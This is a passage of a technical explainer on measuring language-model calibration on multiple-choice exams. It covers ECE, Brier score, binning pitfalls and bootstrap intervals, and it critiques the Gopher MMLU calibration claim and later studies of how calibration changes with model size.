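Log loss uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the squared difference:

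Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For the example it is .594. The two scores differ most on confident errors. The Brier score for an answer never exceeds 1, while the log loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a confidence of .95, 6.9 at .999 and infinite at 1. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate a model's log loss. When researchers score the whole distribution over the options, log loss is usually the average of −ln(probability of the correct option).

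### Why honest probabilities score best

Both scores are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), by the 1970s researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology were developing such rules into a general method for assessing forecasts.

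A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose an answer is right with probability r and the model reports q. Its expected score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q equals r. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score.

Using the absolute difference between q and the outcome instead of the squared difference breaks this property. If r is .7, an honest report of .7 has an expected error of .7 × .3 + .3 × .7 = .42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of .30. A model scored this way would do best by always exaggerating. The ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either.

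### How to divide the answers into bins

Equal-width bins cover equal stretches of the confidence scale, such as .8 to .9 and .9 to 1. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, so their edges depend on the model. With equal-count bins, every weight n/N is the same, so the ECE is a simple average of the gaps.

Equal-width and equal-count bins can give quite different pictures of a very confident model. Suppose 820 of 1,000 answers have a confidence above .9. Using ten equal-width bins puts all 820 into one point, which mixes answers at .91 with answers at .9999, and leaves only 180 answers for the other nine bins. With ten equal-count bins, about eight points are above .9 and only two are below it.

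Roelofs and colleagues compared the schemes by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew, and found that equal-count bins gave estimates closer to that error. The simulations were based on image classifiers, so the result may not hold to the same degree for exams. Equal-width bins remain common, though some studies modify them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the usual ten bins plus an eleventh for confidences of exactly 1.

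The number of bins also affects the ECE. Splitting a bin in two never lowers the ECE, and raises it if a positive and a negative gap that cancelled in the larger bin now both count. An ECE from 100 bins therefore tends to be higher than one from ten bins on the same answers. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived limits on the resulting error for both schemes, and the number of bins that minimises it. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the number of questions.

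*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes a method that determines the bins from the data. The method assumes that accuracy shouldn't fall as confidence rises. It sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls. If answers around .60 were right 55% of the time and answers around .65 only 50% of the time, the method would pool them. Two researchers who use it on the same answers get the same diagram, but they might not if each picked the bins.

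### The top answer or all the options

A four-option question yields four probabilities, and a researcher can compute the ECE from only the highest or from all four. Using all four can halve the ECE for the same model. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of .9 and is right 70% of the time. The other three options each get .033, and each is correct on 10% of questions. The ECE is then .2 using only the top answer and .1 using all four.

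Scoring the top answers alone gives an ECE of .20. Scoring all the options gives a gap of .20 on a quarter of the probabilities and a gap of .067 on the other three-quarters, so the ECE is

¼ × .20 + ¾ × .067 = .10

The probabilities for a question add up to 1, and exactly one option is correct. If the top answer's probability is .20 too high, the other options' probabilities must be .20 too low in total. Averaging these two errors over four probabilities gives an ECE of .10. With ten options, as on MMLU-Pro, the same model would have an ECE of .04.

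Scoring every option also tests whether options with a probability of .03 are right 3% of the time, and it is better for comparing Brier scores. *ConfidenceBench* gives .1875 as the score of a model that guesses among four options with a confidence of .25. The example model, with 64% accuracy, has a top-answer score of .1975, which is worse. The guesser does well because its answers are usually wrong and it gives them low confidence. Averaged over all four options, the example model's Brier score is .126 if it divides its remaining probability equally among the other three, while the guesser's is still .1875. Some studies add up the four squared differences instead of averaging them, which makes every score four times as large.

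Three studies that appear throughout the literature on exam calibration made different choices:

| Study | Models | Bins | Probabilities in the ECE | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Mainly base | 10, equal count | Top answer | None or several |
| Plaut and colleagues | Post-trained | 10, equal count | Top answer, not normalised | None |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base and post-trained | 10, equal width | All four options | None |

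Their figures are not directly comparable. The 6.6% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report for the base model Llama 3.1 8B could be about 13% for top answers alone, if the model's errors follow the pattern in the example. Within a single paper, Kadavath and colleagues plot all the options in their calibration charts but compute the ECE from top answers, so a reader can't recover their ECE by measuring gaps on the charts.

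Replies without a usable answer also need a rule, because leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Plaut and colleagues counted these replies as wrong with a confidence of zero, which lowers accuracy but adds no calibration error. This affected only 0.3% of their replies. *ConfidenceBench* instead gives each one a random answer and a confidence of 25%.

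### Small exams inflate the error

A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 tosses. In the same way, a perfectly calibrated model will rarely have exactly the expected accuracy in every bin. The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up where they would otherwise cancel out. For a bin with n answers of confidence p, the average gap due to chance is roughly

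.8 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With 100 answers in a bin, sampling error alone produces an average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence of .040 at a confidence of .5 and .032 at .8. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidences lie mostly in that range will therefore have an ECE of about .03 to .04. Four times as many questions would halve its ECE. On GPQA's 448 questions, or about 45 in each of ten bins, the same model would have an ECE of about .05 to .06.

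For the 200 answers in the example, the formula gives .044. The ECE of .06 is not much higher, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE at least that large by chance on about one exam in six. The strong evidence of overconfidence is in the top bin of the diagram, and averaging that bin with the other three hides most of the overconfidence.

Chance also inflates the ECE by different amounts for different models. At 100 answers per bin, the inflation is .040 for a model whose confidences are all near .5 but only .017 for one whose confidences are all near .95. Even if both are perfectly calibrated, the more accurate model will look better calibrated.

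The number of bins can reverse a trend. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) plotted ECE against error rate for a family of image classifiers. The relationship was close to a straight line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. The paper tried 15, 100 and 5,000 bins, with only eight images per bin at 5,000. A claim that calibration improves or worsens with accuracy should therefore hold for several numbers of bins.

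One correction subtracts the part of each squared gap expected from chance, which is about accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n when the confidences within a bin are similar. In the example, this lowers the RMS error from .069 to .026. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes a similar subtraction for the ordinary ECE but describes it as a heuristic. Roelofs and colleagues compared subtraction with their own method, which keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated models and their own method worked better for miscalibrated ones.

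*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the inflation by splitting the questions into two parts. The researcher uses one part to learn how to correct the confidences and the other to measure how much the correction helps. A correction that only fits chance differences won't help on new questions, so it can't create an apparent calibration error. However, a poor correction makes the error look too small.

### Opposite errors cancel within a bin

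Binning can also make the ECE too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from .65 to .85 contains 50 answers at .72 confidence, of which 31 are right, and 50 at .78, of which 44 are right. The accuracies are .62 and .88, so the confidence is .10 too high in the first group and .10 too low in the second. But the bin as a whole has a mean confidence of .75 and an accuracy of .75, so its gap is zero.

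Dividing the bin at .75 reveals both errors. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer answers, which increases the inflation from chance. Minderer and colleagues describe the two effects as biases in opposite directions, and an ECE can be too high or too low depending on which is larger.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the ECE as a precaution. The bins in the example are up to .20 wide, so the total could be as high as .06 + .20 = .26. That is too cautious to be of much use, but it does show how little four wide bins can rule out.

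Pooling several exams can hide errors in the same way. Plaut and colleagues combined the answers from five exams in their calibration graph. Drawing a separate diagram for each exam guards against this.

### A constant confidence can have no error at all

If every confidence in the example were .64, the model's overall accuracy, all 200 answers would fall into the same bin. The bin's average confidence would equal its accuracy, so the ECE would be zero. But nobody could use these confidences to find the likely errors, because they would be the same for every answer.

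| Measure | Original confidences | .64 for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .64 | .64 |
| ECE | .06 | 0 |
| Brier score | .1975 | .2304 |
| Log loss | .594 | .653 |
| AUROC | .73 | .50 |

The useless confidences improve only the ECE. The Brier score and log loss get worse because they are proper scoring rules and the change removes information about individual questions. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same trick, calls it "absurd", and uses it to argue that a low ECE doesn't make a model useful.

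The AUROC falls to the level of a coin toss. To compute it by hand, the researcher pairs each right answer with each wrong one and counts:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 128 right answers and 72 wrong ones, which makes 9,216 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5,804 pairs, and 1,908 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 6,758/9,216, or .73.

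A low ECE can be misleading even when no one has tried to manipulate it. A model that assigns a confidence of about .97 to every answer and gets 95% of them right has an ECE of about .02. Müller and colleagues warn of such deceptively low figures for post-trained models that put nearly all their probability on one option. The risk grows as exam scores approach the maximum, because high confidence on every question then nearly matches the model's accuracy.

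### Bootstrap intervals

Researchers usually use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of an ECE computed from a few hundred questions. With 200 questions, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement and recomputes the ECE. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. If the ECE covers all the options, the researcher has to resample whole questions rather than individual options, because the four probabilities for a question depend on one another.

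To compare two models or two prompts, the researcher computes both ECEs on the same draws of questions and takes their difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with 1,000 draws. This paired comparison is more sensitive because a draw with many hard questions affects both ECEs.

Bootstrap intervals measure how much the ECE varies but don't correct its upward bias. Resampling increases that bias by adding chance differences to those already in the data. Because the ECE also can't be negative, its interval will nearly always lie above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. An interval of .03 to .09 therefore doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

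A better test is to keep the model's confidences and simulate the answers, making each one right with a probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of ECEs a calibrated model would get on the same exam. The signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy is also useful, because it can be positive or negative. In the example, the difference is .06, with a 95% interval from about 0 to .12.

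### Smoothing instead of binning

A tiny change in confidence can move an answer into another bin and change the ECE abruptly. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving average. The method subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, which gives +.05 for a right answer at .95 and −.95 for a wrong one. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages these differences, giving the most weight to the nearest answers. The smoothed ECE is the average absolute value of these local averages. The matching diagram shows a continuous curve instead of separate points.

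The width of the moving average plays the same role as the bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose it automatically. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the width must equal the smoothed ECE it produces, a value that a computer finds by binary search. Worse-calibrated models therefore get heavier smoothing. In their study of language models, Nakkiran and colleagues instead fixed the width at .05, so two smoothed ECEs can also follow different conventions.

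Smoothing removes the arbitrary edges, but it doesn't detect uninformative confidences. A constant confidence of .64 still has a smoothed ECE of zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed diagrams made it hard to compare two methods of correcting confidences, and recommended plotting calibration alongside a measure of how informative the confidences are.

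### What to report together

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a calibration column next to accuracy. If that column showed only the ECE, a model could rank first by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) reports the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC together for this reason, and the pitfalls above are reasons to report a few more items.

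A report should start with the number of questions, the accuracy and the mean confidence. The difference between accuracy and mean confidence shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, and the number of questions helps show how much random variation to expect. The ECE should be reported with the bins used, the probabilities it covers, a bootstrap interval and the value that a calibrated model would get on the same exam. The report should also include a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss, an AUROC, and a reliability diagram with the number of answers at each point.

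The entry for the example would list 200 questions, an accuracy of .64, a mean confidence of .70, a top-answer ECE of .06 in four bins divided at .45, .65 and .85 (.044 expected from a calibrated model), a Brier score of .1975 and an AUROC of .73. The diagram beside it would show 70 answers with a mean confidence of .95, of which 86% were right.

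## What the Gopher result shows

In December 2021, DeepMind published *Scaling Language Models*, a long report on its language model Gopher. Its evidence on calibration is two sentences and a figure. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) concluded from the figure that Gopher "produces a calibrated prediction" on MMLU. They gave almost none of the numbers a calibration report should contain, so the strength of the claim depends on what this kind of figure can show.

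### Earlier findings of overconfidence

In 2021, earlier research gave good reason to expect a very large neural network to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared old and new image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a newer design, made fewer mistakes but had an ECE of 16.53%. The ECE also rose when the team increased a ResNet's depth or width alone. A network that sorted news articles into 20 topics was poorly calibrated too, with an ECE of 8%.

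Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce its log loss on those examples by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the log loss on test images got worse even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse. They did not claim to have proved the cause. They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on separate data. This cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any of its answers.

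The link between size and overconfidence in image classifiers was already weakening when Gopher appeared. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families in 2021 and found that several of the newest families were both accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher calibration error on ordinary test images, but larger models were better calibrated on altered or unusual images.

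There was less evidence on language models, and it was no more encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues cited the work on image classifiers when they tested GPT-3 on MMLU. Their subject-by-subject comparison showed the gaps of up to 24 points described earlier. They also computed one RMS calibration error from individual questions, which was 19.4% for GPT-3 in elementary mathematics without solved examples.

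### The test on MMLU

Gopher is a base model with 280 billion parameters. It is the largest of six models that DeepMind trained on the same dataset, the smallest of which has 44 million parameters. DeepMind (2021) announced the models on 8 December 2021 and published a chart comparing the MMLU accuracy of Gopher, GPT-3 and human experts by category. The method is in section D.7 of the full report.

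Rae and colleagues began each prompt with a line describing a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answering multiple-choice questions about the subject. They followed it with five solved questions and then the new question, with options labelled (A) to (D) and "Answer:" at the end. In the solved questions, the answer line repeated the label and text of the right option. For the new question, they scored only the labels, " (A)", " (B)" and so on, including the space in front, and took the most probable one as the answer. They did not fine-tune the model.

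Section D.7 doesn't specify whether the probabilities in the calibration figure were normalised, but normalising should make little difference after five examples in the same format.

Gopher answered 60.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 43.9%. The same section compares Gopher's score with the predictions of 77 professional forecasters, but that comparison concerns accuracy, not calibration.

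Section D.7 gives neither Gopher's largest gap between confidence and accuracy in a subject nor the correlation between the two across subjects. If it did, the fair comparison would be with GPT-3's results with solved examples, because both models' prompts included them. Even then, both the model and the prompt would differ. The prompt Hendrycks and colleagues printed has a space after "Answer:", and they scored the letter without a space, which later work found raises the ECE of some models by several points. Some of Gopher's apparent advantage could therefore come from the format of its answer labels.

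### Each point is a subject

The caption of the calibration figure reads "Gopher calibration on MMLU. Each point represents a topic." If the figure follows the one in the MMLU paper, each point shows the model's mean confidence on a subject's questions against its accuracy on them. In a standard reliability diagram, such as those of Guo and colleagues, each point represents a group of answers with similar confidence, regardless of subject.

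The two kinds of diagram look alike but test different things. Suppose a subject has 100 questions, and the model's answers fall into two groups:

| | Questions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 50 | .9 | 35 | .7 |
| Unsure answers | 50 | .3 | 25 | .5 |
| Whole subject | 100 | .6 | 60 | .6 |

The subject's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so its point lies exactly on the diagonal. But every single confidence is wrong by .20, and the question-level ECE is

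½ × |.7 − .9| + ½ × |.5 − .3| = .20

This error is larger than the ResNet's on CIFAR-100. A user who accepted only the answers with .9 confidence would expect 5 errors in 50 and get 15. The Brier score is .27, and the model could lower it to .24 by giving every answer a confidence of .6. In principle, all 57 subjects could contain errors of this kind, and a diagram with one point per subject would still show a perfect diagonal.

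Medical statisticians use the term mean calibration for a match between predictions and outcomes on average, which was the loosest test of the rain forecaster earlier. Moderate calibration, the standard in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, requires a match at every predicted risk. *Calibration* (2019) places weak calibration between the two. It requires a match on average and predictions that are not too extreme or too timid on average. Statisticians check for extreme or timid predictions with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The slope is about .28 in the 100-question example.

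A diagram of subjects compares the model's average confidence with its average accuracy in each of the 57 subjects. A gap between the two averages shows that the model is miscalibrated in that subject, unless the gap is due to sampling error. The ECE is at least as large as this gap, so GPT-3's 24-point gap in one subject means that its question-level ECE there is at least 0.24. A gap of zero leaves the ECE unknown.

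Subject-level diagrams can reveal errors that cancel out when a standard diagram pools the subjects, such as overconfidence in mathematics and underconfidence in history. A thorough study would therefore publish both kinds of diagram.

### What the spread of subjects rules out

Averages still provide some evidence about calibration. Gopher's accuracy ranges from 23.7% in high school mathematics to 84.2% in world religions, and points close to the diagonal across that range would rule out several kinds of miscalibration.

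One possible failure is confidence that doesn't vary by subject. If Gopher's mean confidence were .6 in every subject, the points would form a vertical line. Another is general overconfidence, which would put most of the points below the diagonal. A high correlation between confidence and accuracy would not rule this out, because a model that is 20 points too confident in every subject has a correlation of 1.

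The diagram also gives some evidence about individual questions. Suppose the errors in the example were the same in every subject, with answers at .9 right 70% of the time and answers at .3 right 50% of the time. Subjects would differ only in their mix of the two groups. A subject with 80% of its answers at .9 would have a mean confidence of .78 and an accuracy of .66, while a subject with 20% at .9 would have a mean confidence of .42 and an accuracy of .54. The points would lie along a line much flatter than the diagonal, and no subject could have an accuracy below .5 or above .7. Question-level errors would be invisible in the diagram only if they differed between subjects in a way that made them cancel within each one. That is possible, but it is a more contrived failure than confidence that is too extreme everywhere.

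The errors can be larger in some subjects than in others. If the probabilities of the four options are normalised, the top option's confidence is at least .25. In high school mathematics, where Gopher's accuracy is close to chance, a point can therefore be near the diagonal only if nearly all the confidences are close to .25. In a subject with 60% accuracy, the confidences could be almost anywhere between .25 and 1.

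Most of the variation in correctness that users want confidence to predict is also within subjects. The accuracies in the paper's table have a standard deviation of about 16 points between subjects, which is a variance of roughly .027. At 60% accuracy, the total variance of right and wrong answers is .6 × .4 = .24, so differences between subjects make up only about a tenth of it. A model that gave every question a confidence equal to its accuracy on that subject would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence could not separate an easy history question from a hard one.

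### Chance moves the points

A subject with few questions gives an imprecise accuracy. For 100 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

√(.6 × .4 / 100) = .049

or about 5 points. A perfectly calibrated model would land more than 10 points from the diagonal in about one such subject in 20. MMLU's subjects vary greatly in size, from 100 test questions to 1,534 in professional law, according to the counts in Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. In professional law, the standard error of Gopher's accuracy is only 1.3 points. A point 8 points from the diagonal could be noise in a small subject, whereas in professional law it would be clear evidence of miscalibration.

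The same calculation applies to GPT-3. Its largest gap with solved examples, 14 points, is a little under three standard errors for a subject with 100 questions. If all 57 subjects were that small, a perfectly calibrated model would have at least one gap this large about a quarter of the time. Most subjects are larger, so the true chance is lower, but the 14-point gap alone is weaker evidence of miscalibration than its size suggests. The 24-point gap without examples is nearly five standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

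Grouping the answers by confidence would have been stricter and more precise. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so ten bins with equal counts would hold about 1,400 answers each. By the formula for chance gaps given earlier, a perfectly calibrated model would then have an ECE of only about .01. The researchers already had the necessary probabilities, because they used them to choose Gopher's answers.

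### No error score and no trend with size

The caption and text of section D.7 give no calibration error for either questions or subjects, so readers can judge only by eye how close the points are to the diagonal. The section also omits Gopher's mean confidence over the whole exam. With 14,079 questions, the difference between that mean and the accuracy of 60.0% would have been precise to less than half a point and would have shown any overall overconfidence.

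The caption and text also don't mention the smaller models' calibration, so the result is not evidence that calibration improves with size. The Gopher family was poorly suited to testing that anyway. The second-largest model, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 29.5% on MMLU, where guessing would be expected to score 25%, and the models below it did even worse. A model that guesses can be calibrated just by giving each answer equal probability. Calibration scores for the whole family would therefore have compared one model that could do the exam with several that couldn't, with no models between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters.

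Comparing Gopher with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Gopher has only 1.6 times as many parameters, and DeepMind used its own training data. Books made up 27% of the training data for Gopher and 16% for GPT-3. Rae and colleagues point out that a comparison with earlier models tests their dataset and model together.

### MMLU questions in the training data

Gopher may have memorized some of its answers. For older benchmarks, DeepMind removed training documents that shared too many word sequences with the test. It didn't do this for MMLU, which Rae and colleagues count among the tests built after DeepMind assembled its training data in November 2020. Retraining such a large model was too expensive, so they reported the results with a warning that test questions might have leaked into the training set. The risk is real for MMLU because its questions come from free websites and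 documents, which could have been in the training data even if the benchmark itself wasn't.

Leaked questions can make a model look better calibrated than it is on new ones. Suppose Gopher had memorised a fifth of the exam and answered those questions correctly with a confidence of 1. If it had a confidence of .6 and an accuracy of .5 on the rest, its overall accuracy would be .60, its actual score, and its overall confidence would be .68. Its overconfidence would be 10 points on the unfamiliar questions but only 8 points on the whole exam. A larger share of memorised questions would reduce the overall figure further.

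Some evidence suggests that memorisation was limited. Gopher scored 25.0% in abstract algebra and 23.7% in high school mathematics, which is no better than guessing, so it can't have memorised the answers to the whole exam. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 for memorisation by checking whether it did better in subjects whose questions it found more predictable. It did worse in those subjects, with a correlation of −.56 when it was given solved examples. They also noted that most of their sources printed questions and answers on separate pages. But they tested a different model with different training data, and none of this evidence rules out leakage in particular subjects.

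### What the claim is worth

Taken at face value, the figure shows that a very large base model's mean confidence can be close to its accuracy in many different subjects when it is given lettered options and five solved examples. Section D.7 mentions no temperature scaling or other correction. The result was an advance on GPT-3's, and it contradicted the idea that a network of this size must be overconfident. But the figure shows only averages for 57 subjects, so it can't establish that Gopher is calibrated in the sense that its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. That may well be true, and Nakkiran and colleagues later found, using a method based on repeated sampling, that base models were well calibrated.

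The result mattered mostly because it prompted a larger study at Anthropic, in which Kadavath and colleagues grouped individual predictions by probability instead of by subject.

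## Testing whether larger models are better calibrated

The strongest evidence that larger base language models are better calibrated on exams is Anthropic's 2022 study. In newer base models, the same measure improves much less with size. Accuracy complicates every comparison, because a model can lower its calibration error just by getting more answers right. Researchers often assume that larger language models are better calibrated, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies for this. One of them, by Minderer and colleagues (2021), tested image classifiers and mostly found the opposite on ordinary test images.

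### What a fair comparison requires

The models should be base models from one family, trained in the same way on the same data, so that they differ only in size. Kadavath and colleagues came close. They used one training setup for four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, and trained each on 850 billion tokens. Publicly released families are often less uniform. Qwen3 30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, while Qwen3 4B uses all 4 billion, so the larger model does less computation per token. Two sizes are also too few, because an oddity in one of the models would look like a trend.

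Researchers should give every model the same prompt, but a prompt can suit some model sizes better than others. They should therefore normalise the probabilities over the answer letters and report the letters' total probability before normalisation. They should also leave out models that do no better than guessing. A small model that guesses can still be well calibrated, so including it could make calibration seem to worsen with size. Kadavath and colleagues excluded models below 800 million parameters because those models did poorly on many of the exams.

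One exam isn't enough, because it may have a flaw that favours certain models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) describes a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in which the right answer came first in all 817 questions. A model biased towards option A would have looked accurate, and its confidence in A would have looked justified. Shen shuffled the options before testing any models.

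The exams also have to be long enough to reveal a difference in calibration between models. At a typical confidence of .75, the gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points for 285 questions and 0.4 points for the whole MMLU test. The standard error of the difference between two models' gaps is about 1.4 times as large if their errors are unrelated.

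*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses paired resampling to compare Qwen models of different sizes, but on predictions in 96 source texts rather than exam answers. It gives an interval for each difference in ECE and notes that the intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons. In 20 comparisons between equally calibrated models, about one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance.

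### Anthropic's four models

Kadavath and colleagues tested their models on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and on two exams that were hard for models at the time, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. On BIG-Bench, this held both when the models chose among lettered options and when they judged single answers as true or false. Earlier work had found that larger models could do worse on TruthfulQA, but they didn't in this study, where the models saw the options before choosing.

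The BIG-Bench collaboration had already tested a wide range of models on its own tasks and, according to Kadavath and colleagues, had also found that calibration improves with size. The trend is therefore less likely to be specific to Anthropic's models. BIG-Bench's default layout doesn't label answers with letters, so the trend probably doesn't depend entirely on the lettered format either.

The 2022 study reports calibration error for each model size only in charts, without uncertainty intervals. A reader can see the direction of the trend but can't calculate how much each increase in size contributed or tell whether the improvement was slowing by 52 billion parameters.

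Accuracy also rose with size, so it might explain the better calibration. Kadavath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy on each BIG-Bench task so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 1, then compared it with the ECE on that task. They found no noticeable correlation, which is evidence that models aren't automatically better calibrated on tasks where they are more accurate. But tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, and testing whether accuracy explains the effect of size requires comparing models on the same task. A larger model could still have a lower ECE on a given task mainly because it answers more questions correctly.

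### Newer base models on MMLU

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published the most useful recent figures, which compare a small and a large base model from each of three families. The models answered MMLU questions without solved examples. The ECE and Brier score cover all four answer options.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, answer probabilities | Brier score, answer probabilities | ECE, P(True) |
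|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | .066 | .171 | .191 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | .057 | .123 | .027 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | .043 | .171 | .164 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | .040 | .114 | .133 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | .062 | .197 | .021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | .103 | .142 | .043 |

Measured from answer probabilities, ECE fell with model size by .009 for Llama and .003 for Qwen, but rose by .041 for Gemma. The paper's table gives no confidence intervals, and the sample, inferred from the accuracies, was probably only 285 questions. On an exam that short, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly .02 over all four options. For an overconfident model, this ECE is about half the gap between confidence and accuracy on the top answer, so the standard error of a difference between two models is roughly .018. The changes for Llama and Qwen are well within one standard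 error. Gemma's rise is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

Gemma's rise in ECE may still have more to do with the prompt than with calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe reading the probabilities of the answer tokens directly and don't mention normalising them. When Müller and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, with a different prompt, none of the four answer letters was among the 20 most likely tokens. If the four letters together had only 60% of the probability, each option would get .15 on average, while a quarter of the options are right. The missing probability alone would then produce an ECE of at least .10, about what the 27-billion-parameter model got.

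The Brier score improved substantially with size in all three families. Part of the score depends only on the share of options that are correct, which is one in four for all six models, so a lower score must come from better calibration or from better separation of right options from wrong ones. Since the ECE hardly changed for Llama and Qwen, most of their gain probably came from better separation. Gemma 3 4B's score of .197 is worse than the .1875 that a model would get by giving every option 25%, so its lower ECE doesn't mean that its probabilities were more useful than those of the 27-billion-parameter model.

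The last column of the table shows how much the effect of model size depends on the method researchers use to measure confidence. For P(True), they show the model one option at a time, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "true". By this measure, Llama's ECE fell from .191 in the smaller model to .027 in the larger one, a much greater improvement than its answer probabilities showed. Qwen's fell modestly, and Gemma's rose from .021 to .043. The smaller Llama seems to have mostly lacked the larger one's ability to judge a proposed answer, even though their answer probabilities were about equally well calibrated.

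The results from these six models don't refute the 2022 trend. The new test used two sizes per family, one exam and few questions, and its smallest model may already be better than Anthropic's small models were in 2022. But if calibration still improved strongly with size, increasing Llama's parameters ninefold should have lowered its ECE by more than .009.

*Truth in Contrast* (2026), which covers base and post-trained models, found that larger models were often, but not always, better at separating true statements from false ones.

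### Confidence from repeated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between capability and calibration in base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. The models they tested had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from several families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This fits their theory of why base models are calibrated, which does not explicitly involve model size.

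Nakkiran and colleagues had models answer open questions about trivia and mathematics, without lettered options, after five solved examples. They drew 50 answers to each question, and a stronger language model or a set of text rules grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 were "Paris", the model's answer was Paris and its confidence was .70. The researchers acknowledge that studies using answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions had found better calibration in larger models.

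Both results could be correct, because the two kinds of test require different skills. To answer by letter, a model has to match what it knows to the right letter and produce it. A small model may know the capital of France and still be unable to do this reliably, so its letter probabilities would be poorly calibrated even if the answers it gave in its own words were well calibrated. Some of the improvement that Kadavath and colleagues saw could therefore come from larger models handling the format better.

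Open questions also allow much lower confidence than multiple-choice questions do. A weak model might give 40 different answers to a hard question in 50 attempts, with none appearing more than three times. Its confidence in its most common answer would be at most .06, and that answer would nearly always be wrong, so the model would be well calibrated. On a four-option exam with normalised probabilities, its confidence in its top answer would be at least .25.

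Sampling slightly inflates the estimated confidence, mostly on questions where the model is undecided. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, one of them will usually lead by chance in 50 samples, and the leader's share will average about .56 instead of .50.

Nakkiran and colleagues also plotted calibration error against accuracy rather than the number of parameters. They used accuracy as a proxy for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computation went into a model. This allows comparison across many model families, but differences between families could hide a trend within one. Their study is good evidence that small base models can be well calibrated, but weaker evidence about how answer probabilities change when a developer trains a larger version of the same model.

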